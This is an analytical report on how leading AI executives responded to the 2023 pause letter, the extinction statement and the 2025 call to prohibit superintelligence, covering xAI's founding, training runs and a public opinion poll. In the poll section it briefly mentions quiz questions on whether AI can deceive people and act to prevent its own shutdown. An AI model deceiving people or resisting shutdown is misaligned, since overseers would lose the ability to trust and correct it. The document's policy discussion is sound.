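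Like the institute, OpenAI gave no figure for its threshold, though Altman had found the pause letter lacking in this kind of detail. The omission mattered less in OpenAI's post because Altman and his co-authors were offering initial ideas for an agency that did not exist, whereas the institute wanted companies to act immediately. But readers still could not tell how many more models OpenAI meant to build before the special rules applied.

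If the developers agreed to set the proposed limit on growth at zero for six months, they would have a pause. OpenAI had already raised the idea of a limit in February, when it wrote about limiting the growth of the compute used for new models. The May proposal applied the limit to capability itself, which is closer to what people fear but harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure chips and electricity more easily than how much more capable a model has become.

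Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also explained why they did not propose stopping altogether. They expected superintelligence to bring a much better world, with gains in areas such as education and creative work, and thought that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the benefits are very large, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of developers is growing rapidly, and the technology is already heading that way. Prevention would therefore require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

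This argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against the pause letter. Falling costs could, over decades, put superintelligence within reach of developers whom no inspector knows about. The cost would fall far less during a six-month pause, and the institute was asking only a small group of companies to stop. Altman and his co-authors did not mention the pause letter, so they may not have meant the argument as a reply to it.

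This argument is also in tension with OpenAI's own plan. An agency that tracked computing power around the world and inspected the largest projects would already have much of the information it needed to enforce a temporary halt to those projects. OpenAI could answer that its agency would watch only the biggest developers, while a ban would eventually require watching everybody. But as costs fell, more developers would cross any fixed threshold, and the agency would have to watch them too. If it raised the threshold to keep its task manageable, it would let more developers build systems it had once considered dangerous enough to inspect.

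Only OpenAI proposed this plan. Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman signed the extinction statement, but that does not show that they wanted the agency or a limit on growth.

### Praise and suspicion

The statement quickly drew attention from governments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, responded that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Neither committed their government to a new policy.

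Supporters mainly praised the breadth of the coalition. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who had also signed the pause letter thought a simple claim made it easier to bring people together and keep the discussion on topic. Many people on that forum were already worried about AI, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of wider opinion. Kriti Sharma, a product executive at Thomson Reuters, told Meyer that the signatories were right to recognise the risks, but she also wanted more attention to AI's benefits, such as better access to justice and health services.

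Emily Bender, who had criticised the pause letter, objected that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, complained that the people raising the alarm had poured billions of dollars into AI companies. Hendrycks responded to the charge of distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and he called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks important and urgent as well. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but politicians have limited time, and the signatories had asked them to treat extinction as a priority.

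Other critics suspected a bid for publicity. A company that warns that its product might end humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. Futurism found Altman's signature laughable because he was probably doing more than anyone else to create advanced AI. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested in its headline that the warning might be hype, and Pixel Envy's blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the statement self-serving. It is reasonable to suspect this motive in a chief executive with a product to sell, but it does not explain why Hinton signed after leaving Google, or why so many academics joined him.

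The most specific accusation was that the companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. A columnist in the Telegraph argued that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with strict rules, but that it "can be a killer" for a new entrant. Supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that most of the signatories were academics, who had no market position to defend. One commenter there replied that professors also stood to gain, because a warning about extinction could distract from nearer harms that they were contributing to and could help fix.

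The extinction statement contains no rule that could protect anybody, so this accusation depends on what the companies were asking for elsewhere. Altman had already partly answered it when he told the Senate that regulators should concentrate on companies like his own, and OpenAI's post proposed exempting smaller projects from licences and audits. But a rival that grew large enough to catch up with OpenAI would have lost the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI would have needed a licence too, but it had more money and experience than most newcomers.

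Altman was also selective about regulation. DW reported that he had threatened to leave the European Union over its planned AI rules and then withdrawn the threat. That weakens his claim to welcome oversight in general, though he could consistently support one law and oppose another. Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), he told a Senate committee that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. This is some evidence against a lasting plan to use heavy regulation against competitors, but he may have changed his mind about which rules would help OpenAI.

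## March to December 2023: the chief executives who signed, and what the companies did in the six months

Of the nine executives, only Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque signed the pause letter. Neither had a model close to GPT-4's level, so the letter would not have stopped anything their companies were doing. But Musk had registered an AI company in Nevada 13 days before the letter's date, and the public learned of it only after his signature appeared.

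### Elon Musk and X.AI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million while it was a non-profit, and left its board in 2018. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) dates the founding of his own company, X.AI Corporation, to 9 March 2023. The date comes from a state business filing that surfaced on 14 April, about two weeks after the letter became public. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that Musk was the sole director and that the company had authorised the sale of 100 million shares.

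A registration is weak evidence of an AI programme. Musk had recently merged Twitter into another new company with an "X" name, and X.AI's only other listed officer was Jared Birchall, the director of his family office. The reports about chips are stronger evidence. BusinessWorld relayed a Financial Times story, from the week the registration was discovered, that Musk was planning a start-up to rival OpenAI and had already acquired thousands of processors. He may have bought them before or after he signed the letter, but buying so many suggests that he intended to train a model.

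Accounts of the order of events differ. According to a live courtroom report from 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, as the company became known. The filing date makes that unlikely but not impossible. *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of experts weeks before publication, so Musk could have agreed to an early draft. But when the public saw his name, X.AI had existed for almost three weeks, and he had not announced it.

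Musk publicly launched xAI on 12 July 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. He said that day that he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build an AI and try to do it well. In April he had argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because it would find people interesting.

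Someone can consistently ask everyone to stop and prepare to compete if they refuse. Governments do much the same when they propose an arms treaty and keep building weapons until the other side signs. But a government normally offers to accept the treaty's limits itself, and Musk could not publicly promise that xAI would observe a pause while he was keeping the company's existence quiet.

Musk had also reasoned this way before. He testified in 2026 that he had funded OpenAI partly because he thought Google's approach to AI was not safe enough and wanted "some sort of counterpoint". In a 2016 email, he worried that OpenAI was not moving fast enough to catch up with DeepMind. He twice responded to a leading developer he distrusted by backing a new one. This makes it more believable that he meant his July explanation, though each new company also added to the competition to develop AI.

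The less flattering explanation is that Musk wanted to hold back competitors such as OpenAI while xAI tried to catch up. After he sued OpenAI, the company countersued over his conduct and asked the court to stop him from "further unlawful and unfair action" (OpenAI, 2025). The filing lists the founding of xAI and the letter among several attempts to harm OpenAI, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to ‘take down’ AI rival*. OpenAI says Musk "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and backed a moratorium days later.

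OpenAI has the dates about right, but they don't establish Musk's motive. He had been warning about AI for years before he had a company to protect, as Pichai recalled when asked about the letter. For that motive to make sense, Musk would also have needed to believe that an open letter might make OpenAI stop, which few of the other signatories believed.

### Musk's testimony in 2026

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was now trying to bring down a competitor. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether he had disclosed his new AI company when he signed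 the pause letter.

Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. This is accurate but doesn't answer the question. Even if a letter is non-binding, its readers may want to know that a prominent supporter is about to compete with the companies he wants to restrain. Describing the letter this way after signing it also makes Musk's signature look like less of a commitment, which matters to anyone who cites it as proof that at least one major AI executive was willing to stop.

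Savitt also asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He maintained that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies as such, only to converting a non-profit into one. That position is legally coherent, but it means he knowingly accepted at xAI a safety risk that he had once cited as a reason for making OpenAI a non-profit.

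The trial did not go much further into safety. When Musk's lawyer told the court that "we could all die" because of AI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let him argue this before the jury and pointed out that Musk had founded a for-profit AI company himself. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors were deciding a dispute over OpenAI's change from its original non-profit mission, so their verdict is not evidence of why Musk signed the letter.

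### Emad Mostaque

Mostaque was the only one of the nine who signed while openly running an AI company. His company, Stability AI, was best known for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. As soon as the letter came out, he said on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the text, but that he thought it contained some interesting points.

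Mostaque's support for the letter was lukewarm, because he disliked its main demand, a six-month pause. His signature was more candid than most, since he made his doubts public. Altman, who didn't sign, also agreed with some of the letter but disliked the proposed pause, so their opinions differed less than the list of signatories suggests.

The difference between their companies was much larger. In April 2023, Stability AI released its first StableLM language models, which had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI had published three years earlier, had 175 billion. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but Stability AI's models were clearly not more powerful than GPT-4, so the company did not break the letter's terms by releasing models throughout the six months.

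Mostaque therefore gave up nothing by signing, and Stability AI, like xAI, might have gained from a halt at the top of the field. His signature is evidence that he wanted more caution, or at least more discussion of it. It can't show what he would have done with a frontier model half trained. (He signed the superintelligence statement too, in 2025, after leaving the company.)

### Training runs between March and September 2023

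None of the leading developers announced that it was joining the pause, which would have run until at least late September 2023. It is harder to establish whether any of them trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 during those six months, because the letter set no threshold for "more powerful" and the companies rarely said when a training run began or how much computation it used. The best available evidence is what the companies said at the time and how their later models compared with GPT-4.

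**OpenAI.** After the Senate hearing, Altman continued to deny that OpenAI was training GPT-5. At an event in India in early June, he said of the model, "We are nowhere close to it." According to The Decoder, OpenAI was looking at new ideas that it thought the model would need but could not yet start concrete work on them. Altman also mentioned safety audits among the remaining tasks. The main contrary claim came from analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had inferred in February from Nvidia's sales of graphics chips that GPT-5 training had begun. Altman's account is much better evidence than that inference, because he knew what his company was training and repeated his answer under oath.

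Altman's statements only cover GPT-5. OpenAI did not release a model under that name until August 2025, and in the meantime it released other systems stronger than the original GPT-4, including o1 in 2024. No training run for such a system is known from the six months, but his statements don't rule one out.

They also don't suggest that OpenAI was holding back because of the letter. The Decoder gave several ordinary reasons for the company not to hurry. GPT-4 was new, and OpenAI could still make money by connecting it to plugins and other software. Italy's privacy regulator had also given the company a deadline to make its service comply with European data law.

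Google is the company most likely to have done what the letter opposed. At its developer conference on 10 May, it announced that Google DeepMind was still training Gemini, Google's next flagship model. Google released the first versions on 6 December and reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had beaten GPT-4 on most of the tests Google had chosen.

That is good evidence that, during the six months, Google was training a system it hoped would surpass GPT-4. It is weaker evidence that the finished model was much more powerful, since Google chose the tests and reported its own results. Google also didn't publish the dates of Ultra's final training run, which might have continued after September. But the letter's signatories wanted companies to stop before anyone could know how a large model would turn out, and Google did not stop. This was consistent with Pichai's March interview, in which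 he declined to commit to a pause.

**Anthropic.** In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document that told investors about Anthropic's planned model, provisionally called Claude-Next. The model was meant to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day and to cost about $1 billion over 18 months. The company reportedly warned that the developers with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. A company that believed this would have expected even a short delay to weaken its position, unless its competitors delayed too.

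The document describes a plan to raise money, and Anthropic could have waited out the pause and still begun the run within the 18 months. In July it released Claude 2, which ranked below GPT-4 in most comparisons. It did not claim to have beaten GPT-4 until it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic is not known to have carried out a training run above GPT-4's level during the six months, though early work on Claude 3 could have overlapped with the later part of that period. On 25 September, as the pause would have been ending, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

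**Inflection AI.** Mustafa Suleyman's company released its Inflection-1 model in June and compared it with GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. It raised $1.3 billion the same month and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In November it announced Inflection-2 and ranked it second to GPT-4. Companies seldom understate their results, so this is decent evidence that Inflection had not passed the letter's limit, although it was buying the equipment to do so. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the company with Suleyman, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling in September, though Suleyman may not have shared that view.

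**Meta.** The evidence is clearest for Meta, because it published technical details of Llama 2 and let others download the model in July. The largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta's researchers acknowledged a large gap between it and GPT-4. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned to start training a model in early 2024 that would match GPT-4. Meta was therefore below the limit throughout the six months.

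xAI belongs in the comparison as well, since it was hiring and training by the second half of the period. When it introduced its first model, Grok, in November, its own results put Grok ahead of GPT-3.5 and behind GPT-4.

| Company | Known work in the six months | Run above GPT-4's level | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Products built on GPT-4 | None known | Good for GPT-5, on Altman's word; poor for runs under other names |
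| Google | Training of Gemini | Probable | Good that training was under way; fair on the model's level |
| Anthropic | Claude 2; raising money for a much larger model | None known | Fair; mainly inferred from later releases |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-1; a large new cluster | None known | Fair; the company's own test results |
| Meta | Llama 2 | None known | Good; published model and technical details |
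| xAI | Early work on Grok | None known | Fair; the company's own test results |
| Stability AI | Small language models and image models | None | Good; published model sizes |

Most of these companies would have complied with the letter's main demand without changing their plans, because the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and they were still trying to match it. We can therefore infer little from their conduct in 2023 about whether their leaders would have stopped. Google, which had a lot to lose from a halt, did not pause.

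### What the signatories expected

In the spring of 2023, two students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories. They approached the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of those who responded had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not consider it the right step, so the failure to get one was not plainly a defeat for them.

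Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. All three signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so where people would notice.

The signatories had different audiences in mind. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, believed the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, signed even though he shared essentially the same objection as Pichai, that the companies were unlikely to pause because they didn't trust one another to do the same. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, since he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others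 wanted to alert the public, and one of them, Joe Kwon, said he would be happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed.

The sample is small and was never meant to be representative. About a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, many of those who did had links to one university, and the paper was coursework without peer review. The interviewees did read and approve how the students presented their views. More importantly, most of them were academics. A professor could sign a request he thought unrealistic and carry on with his work, but the head of a frontier AI company would have had to explain why his company's training was continuing. The academics' willingness to overlook the letter's faults doesn't show that Altman or Pichai should have done the same.

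A large majority of the signatories interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, which makes the signatures harder to interpret as a measure of fear. They worried about misinformation, fraud, weapons, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. Signing the extinction statement that followed in May meant agreeing about the danger that many of them doubted. Someone could sensibly sign the pause letter and not the extinction statement, or do the reverse, as Altman did.

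### Tegmark's verdict after six months

No pause had happened by September, when Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, discussed the letter in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether AI development should slow down, without being dismissed as "Luddite scaremongers". In that respect he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter", and he pointed to the Senate hearings and politicians' new willingness to ask questions.

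The students' interviews support Tegmark's later statement that he was after something other than what the letter demanded. He had an obvious reason to say this once the demand had failed, but the signatories were already saying much the same in the spring. Pichai had also guessed in March that the letter was meant to start a conversation. This evidence strengthens Tegmark's claim of success and slightly weakens any criticism of the executives who didn't sign, because it suggests that even the campaign's leader did not expect them to do what the letter asked.

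Tegmark told the Guardian that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race with one another and unable to stop alone. He told Albergotti that in conversations with company leaders and research colleagues, he had seen expected timelines shrink from decades to one or two years. He also thought many of those racing believed the winner would gain enough power to stop everyone else.

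Tegmark's account is second-hand. He named no executives, and none of the nine confirmed in those months having said anything of the kind. Executives might have exaggerated their sympathy when talking to a prominent campaigner for a pause, and Tegmark might have heard more agreement than there was. The account is still plausible, because Pichai had said in public that he couldn't see the point of stopping if others did not. But any leaders who privately wanted a joint pause did not publicly offer in 2023 to stop if the others would.

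By September, Tegmark was putting his hopes in governments. He wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would require companies to show a system was safe before releasing it. Governments could also track large chip purchases and make developers liable for serious harm. He expected such safety standards to cause pauses, as companies waited until they could meet them. He rejected the argument that China would race ahead, since its government had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the United States had and would not want a company to build something that could overthrow it.

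In March 2024, on the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute observed that companies had put vast sums into infrastructure to train even larger systems.

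## October 2025: who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and who did not

The Future of Life Institute launched the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after the pause letter. The heads of the leading US AI companies again did not sign, but this time there is evidence that the institute had invited them.

### The signatories

The first signatories included people who rarely agree about politics. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, signed too. Hardin also listed two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, signed and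 got many of the headlines. The AI scientists included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien (2025) described the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's political movement. Trump's staff were unsympathetic. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.) A week before the launch, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" because one of its executives had warned about the technology. Chief executives could have expected worse treatment for signing a call for prohibition, which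 may have discouraged some of them.

Reported signature counts vary widely because the total rose so quickly. On launch day, Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence'* (2025) reported more than 850, and Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (2025) reported more than 1,000. The Future of Life Institute had probably recruited these people in advance. By that evening, the total had passed 15,000. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* soon reported 32,214, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. The total was close to 65,000 when the institute sent its monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, about ten days after the launch, already more than twice what the pause letter had collected in five weeks.

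The latest figures conflict. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement. On 26 July, the statement's own website, which the institute also runs, showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither page explains the difference. The lower figure is safer to quote because it fits the earlier counts and the website identifies the source of some of the signatures. If it is right, the great majority of signers signed in about the first ten days, and the campaign gained few supporters in the next nine months.

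### The poll

The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was strong public buy-in, among other conditions. A few days before the launch, the institute published a poll to show how little buy-in there was. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. The firm reached them online, by text message and through a survey panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. It gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which covers chance variation in the sample but not the effect of the wording. That effect could be large because respondents first had to read an explanation of the subject.

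Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such systems, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Proponents were said to expect "enormous benefits" and critics to warn of "extreme risks". The introduction is fairly even-handed, except that it includes the alarming timetable without mentioning that other researchers doubt it.

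The survey asked separately about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

| Respondents' position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 22% | 16% |
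| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% for superhuman AI combines the first two rows. Nolan reported it as the share who thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, but almost half of those people didn't want it developed at all. The signatories called for a prohibition that could one day end, which is closest to the view of the 34% who wanted development to wait for proof of safety and control.

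Max Tegmark exaggerated the result when he said in the launch release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted from 100 the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That counts the undecided as opponents, along with people who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also describes the 5% as supporters of the status quo. But Bryson Gillette classed 16% as accepting continued development "under current conditions". That figure is still a small minority, but it is a better measure of support for what the companies were doing.

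Answers to other questions were less one-sided. About two-thirds of respondents considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but about two-thirds also considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it. When asked about approaches to advanced AI in general, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 12% opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, coincidentally the same figure as in the earlier question. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches. Respondents could support several approaches at once, so the answers show which policies people would accept, but not which they would choose if they could have only one.

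Opposition was stronger among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed or developed only after confirmation of safety, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The quiz partly measured awareness of danger, because it included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the gap may not mean that informed people are more cautious in general. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

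The poll is good evidence that most Americans did not want companies to build superhuman AI under the conditions of 2025, at least once someone had explained it to them. It is weaker evidence that they supported a legal prohibition, which the main question did not mention. Two-thirds of respondents thought somebody would develop superhuman AI anyway, and 23% thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent it. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, respondents ranked technology companies fourth, behind scientific organisations and government regulators.

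### The invitation to the chief executives

O'Brien asked Tegmark whether he had approached Elon Musk again. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US AI developers but had not expected them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt an irresistible pressure to keep going.

This remark is the only public evidence of the invitations, and Tegmark did not list the recipients. Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg clearly fit his description, and Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella probably do too. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman ran AI units inside larger companies, so Tegmark may have written to Pichai and Nadella instead.

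| Executive | Signed the superintelligence statement | Invited, on Tegmark's account | Company's response to the Associated Press on launch day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes | No immediate response |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No | Yes | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No | Unclear | No immediate response from Google |
| Sundar Pichai, Google and Alphabet | No | Probably | No immediate response |
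| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Yes | No immediate response |
| Elon Musk, xAI | No | Yes | No immediate response |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No | Probably | None reported |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | No | Unclear | None reported |
| Emad Mostaque, formerly Stability AI | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last column comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'*, a fuller version of the Associated Press story. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The story does not mention a request to Anthropic or Microsoft, so "none reported" does not mean that they ignored one. The executives did not sign, but the evidence does not show that they declined, because failing to answer a reporter within a few hours is not a refusal and no reply from any of them to Tegmark has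 become public.

Even so, their absence in 2025 means more than it did in 2023, because an executive who agreed with the statement had ample opportunity to sign it. A busy executive could have ignored the pause letter's web form. In 2025 the organiser wrote to several of them directly, newspapers around the world covered the launch, and the list stayed open for months. There is no sign that any of the eight has added his name since.

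Tegmark gave the chief executives little reason to sign. He told O'Brien that it was important "to stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. He expected governments to stop the race, as he already had by September 2023, and sought to use public disapproval of the companies to make governments act. A chief executive who signed while his company was openly working towards superintelligence would have been helping to stigmatise his own work. He might also have wanted government intervention but objected to being shamed into accepting it.

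According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, the institute also published comments by several people who had not signed, including Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Musk and Sacks. The comments show that these people had at some point said something about the danger that the institute found useful. They do not show that any of them supported a prohibition, though a careless reader could mistake them for endorsements.

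### Employees and other AI executives

Some employees of these companies did sign, supporting a prohibition on what their employers were trying to build. The institute wrote in its newsletter that the signatories included AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It did not name them or say how many there were, so they may have been a few junior staff or a larger or more senior group.

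The institute did not name any top executives of those four companies in the newsletter or its launch release. Two years earlier, senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. The comparison is rough because several of them had changed jobs by 2025, but senior staff seem to have been much less willing to endorse a prohibition than to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

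Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he signed because he thought the statement was "basically common sense", though he acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy. He also remembered hearing people at OpenAI say that they needed "to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and would not let them build it. This is his recollection of unnamed colleagues, and he had become a critic of the company. If he remembered correctly, those colleagues apparently saw public support as something for the company to win while it developed the technology, rather than as a condition of building superintelligence, as the signatories wanted.

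Emad Mostaque is the only one of the nine executives who signed all three texts. The institute listed him among its "AI company executives", although he had left Stability AI by then. His signature, like the one on the pause letter, did not oblige him to stop anything.

The other AI executive in the newsletter is Peng Zhang, but the institute did not name Zhang's company. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has the same name, but the name is common. If he is the signatory, the head of at least one company fairly close to the frontier was willing to support a prohibition, and the absence of chief executives was mainly an American pattern. His signature would also suggest that Chinese developers might consider stopping.

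### What the executives wanted to build

Zuckerberg was the most open about his aim. In the summer of 2025, he put Meta's most ambitious AI work into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an essay that July, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each user pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. He conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns but did not make scientific consensus or public consent a condition of building it.

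Altman had also stopped treating superintelligence as distant. He wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In September he told a German newspaper that he would be very surprised if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. News reports described this as a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, which slightly overstated what he said. A model could make discoveries beyond any scientist and still be worse than people at other tasks, so it would not meet the superintelligence statement's description.

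In February 2025, Musk told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by about 2029 or 2030. He thought there was an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of annihilation.

The other companies were less clearly aiming at superintelligence. Amodei preferred the term "powerful AI", and Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Hassabis generally talked about AGI. Nolan listed Google DeepMind among the developers pursuing superintelligence, but the survey the institute commissioned named only Meta and OpenAI as intending to build superhuman AI, and listed Google and Anthropic as developers of expert-level AI. Microsoft announced its superintelligence unit the following month.

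The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters only if a company can build AGI without also building superintelligence. A signatory who commented on *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* thought this was impossible and wanted the prohibition to cover AGI as well. He argued that a developer could make a truly human-level system superhuman just by adding hardware, either to speed up its thinking or to run many copies. More hardware might not be enough to outperform all humans at essentially everything, but a faster system that ran around the clock would have a large advantage. If he is right, Amodei and Hassabis had almost as much at stake in the statement as Altman did.

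These forecasts also rule out the possibility that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg left the statement unsigned because they thought superintelligence was far off. According to the same commentary, the statement's most vocal opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own estimate a sensible prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time. Those opponents would have given up little by signing. The three executives were spending billions of dollars on the assumption that superintelligence was much closer, and if they were right, the prohibition might have applied within a few years to systems they had already begun to plan.

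All of them except Zuckerberg, who had long been an optimist, had at some point talked about superintelligence as more than an ordinary product. In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Musk's absence is the most striking of the three. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and signed its pause letter while xAI was still a secret. By October 2025 the company was well known, and signing the call to prohibit superintelligence would have immediately raised questions about when he meant to stop.

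## August 2025 to June 2026: the reasons given for not supporting a pause or a ban

The eight executives who did not sign the superintelligence statement seldom mentioned it afterwards, but several talked about pausing or slowing AI in general. Those remarks are the best public evidence of their reasons for not signing.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, fifteen days after the statement's launch, discusses the dangers of superintelligence but does not mention the call to prohibit it. That month Mustafa Suleyman also made his case for "humanist superintelligence", the aim of Microsoft's new unit. He meant highly capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set, and he proposed building this safer kind of superintelligence as the remedy for the danger.

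Demis Hassabis told a writer that he didn't sign the pause letter "because a six-month moratorium doesn't help." He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, and that a useful pause needed the whole world, including China, to take part and somebody to monitor it. His explanation shows that he disagreed with the letter, but he gave it in hindsight, so it doesn't show how firmly he held that view in March 2023.

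| Date | Speaker | Subject of the remark | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Dario Amodei | Stopping or pausing AI | Not possible |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Slowing the whole field as AI nears recursive self-improvement | A decision for later, informed by safety research |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | Stopping or substantially slowing AI | Untenable, though a slight moderation is possible |
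| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis | A pause that every company and country joined | Would probably support it |
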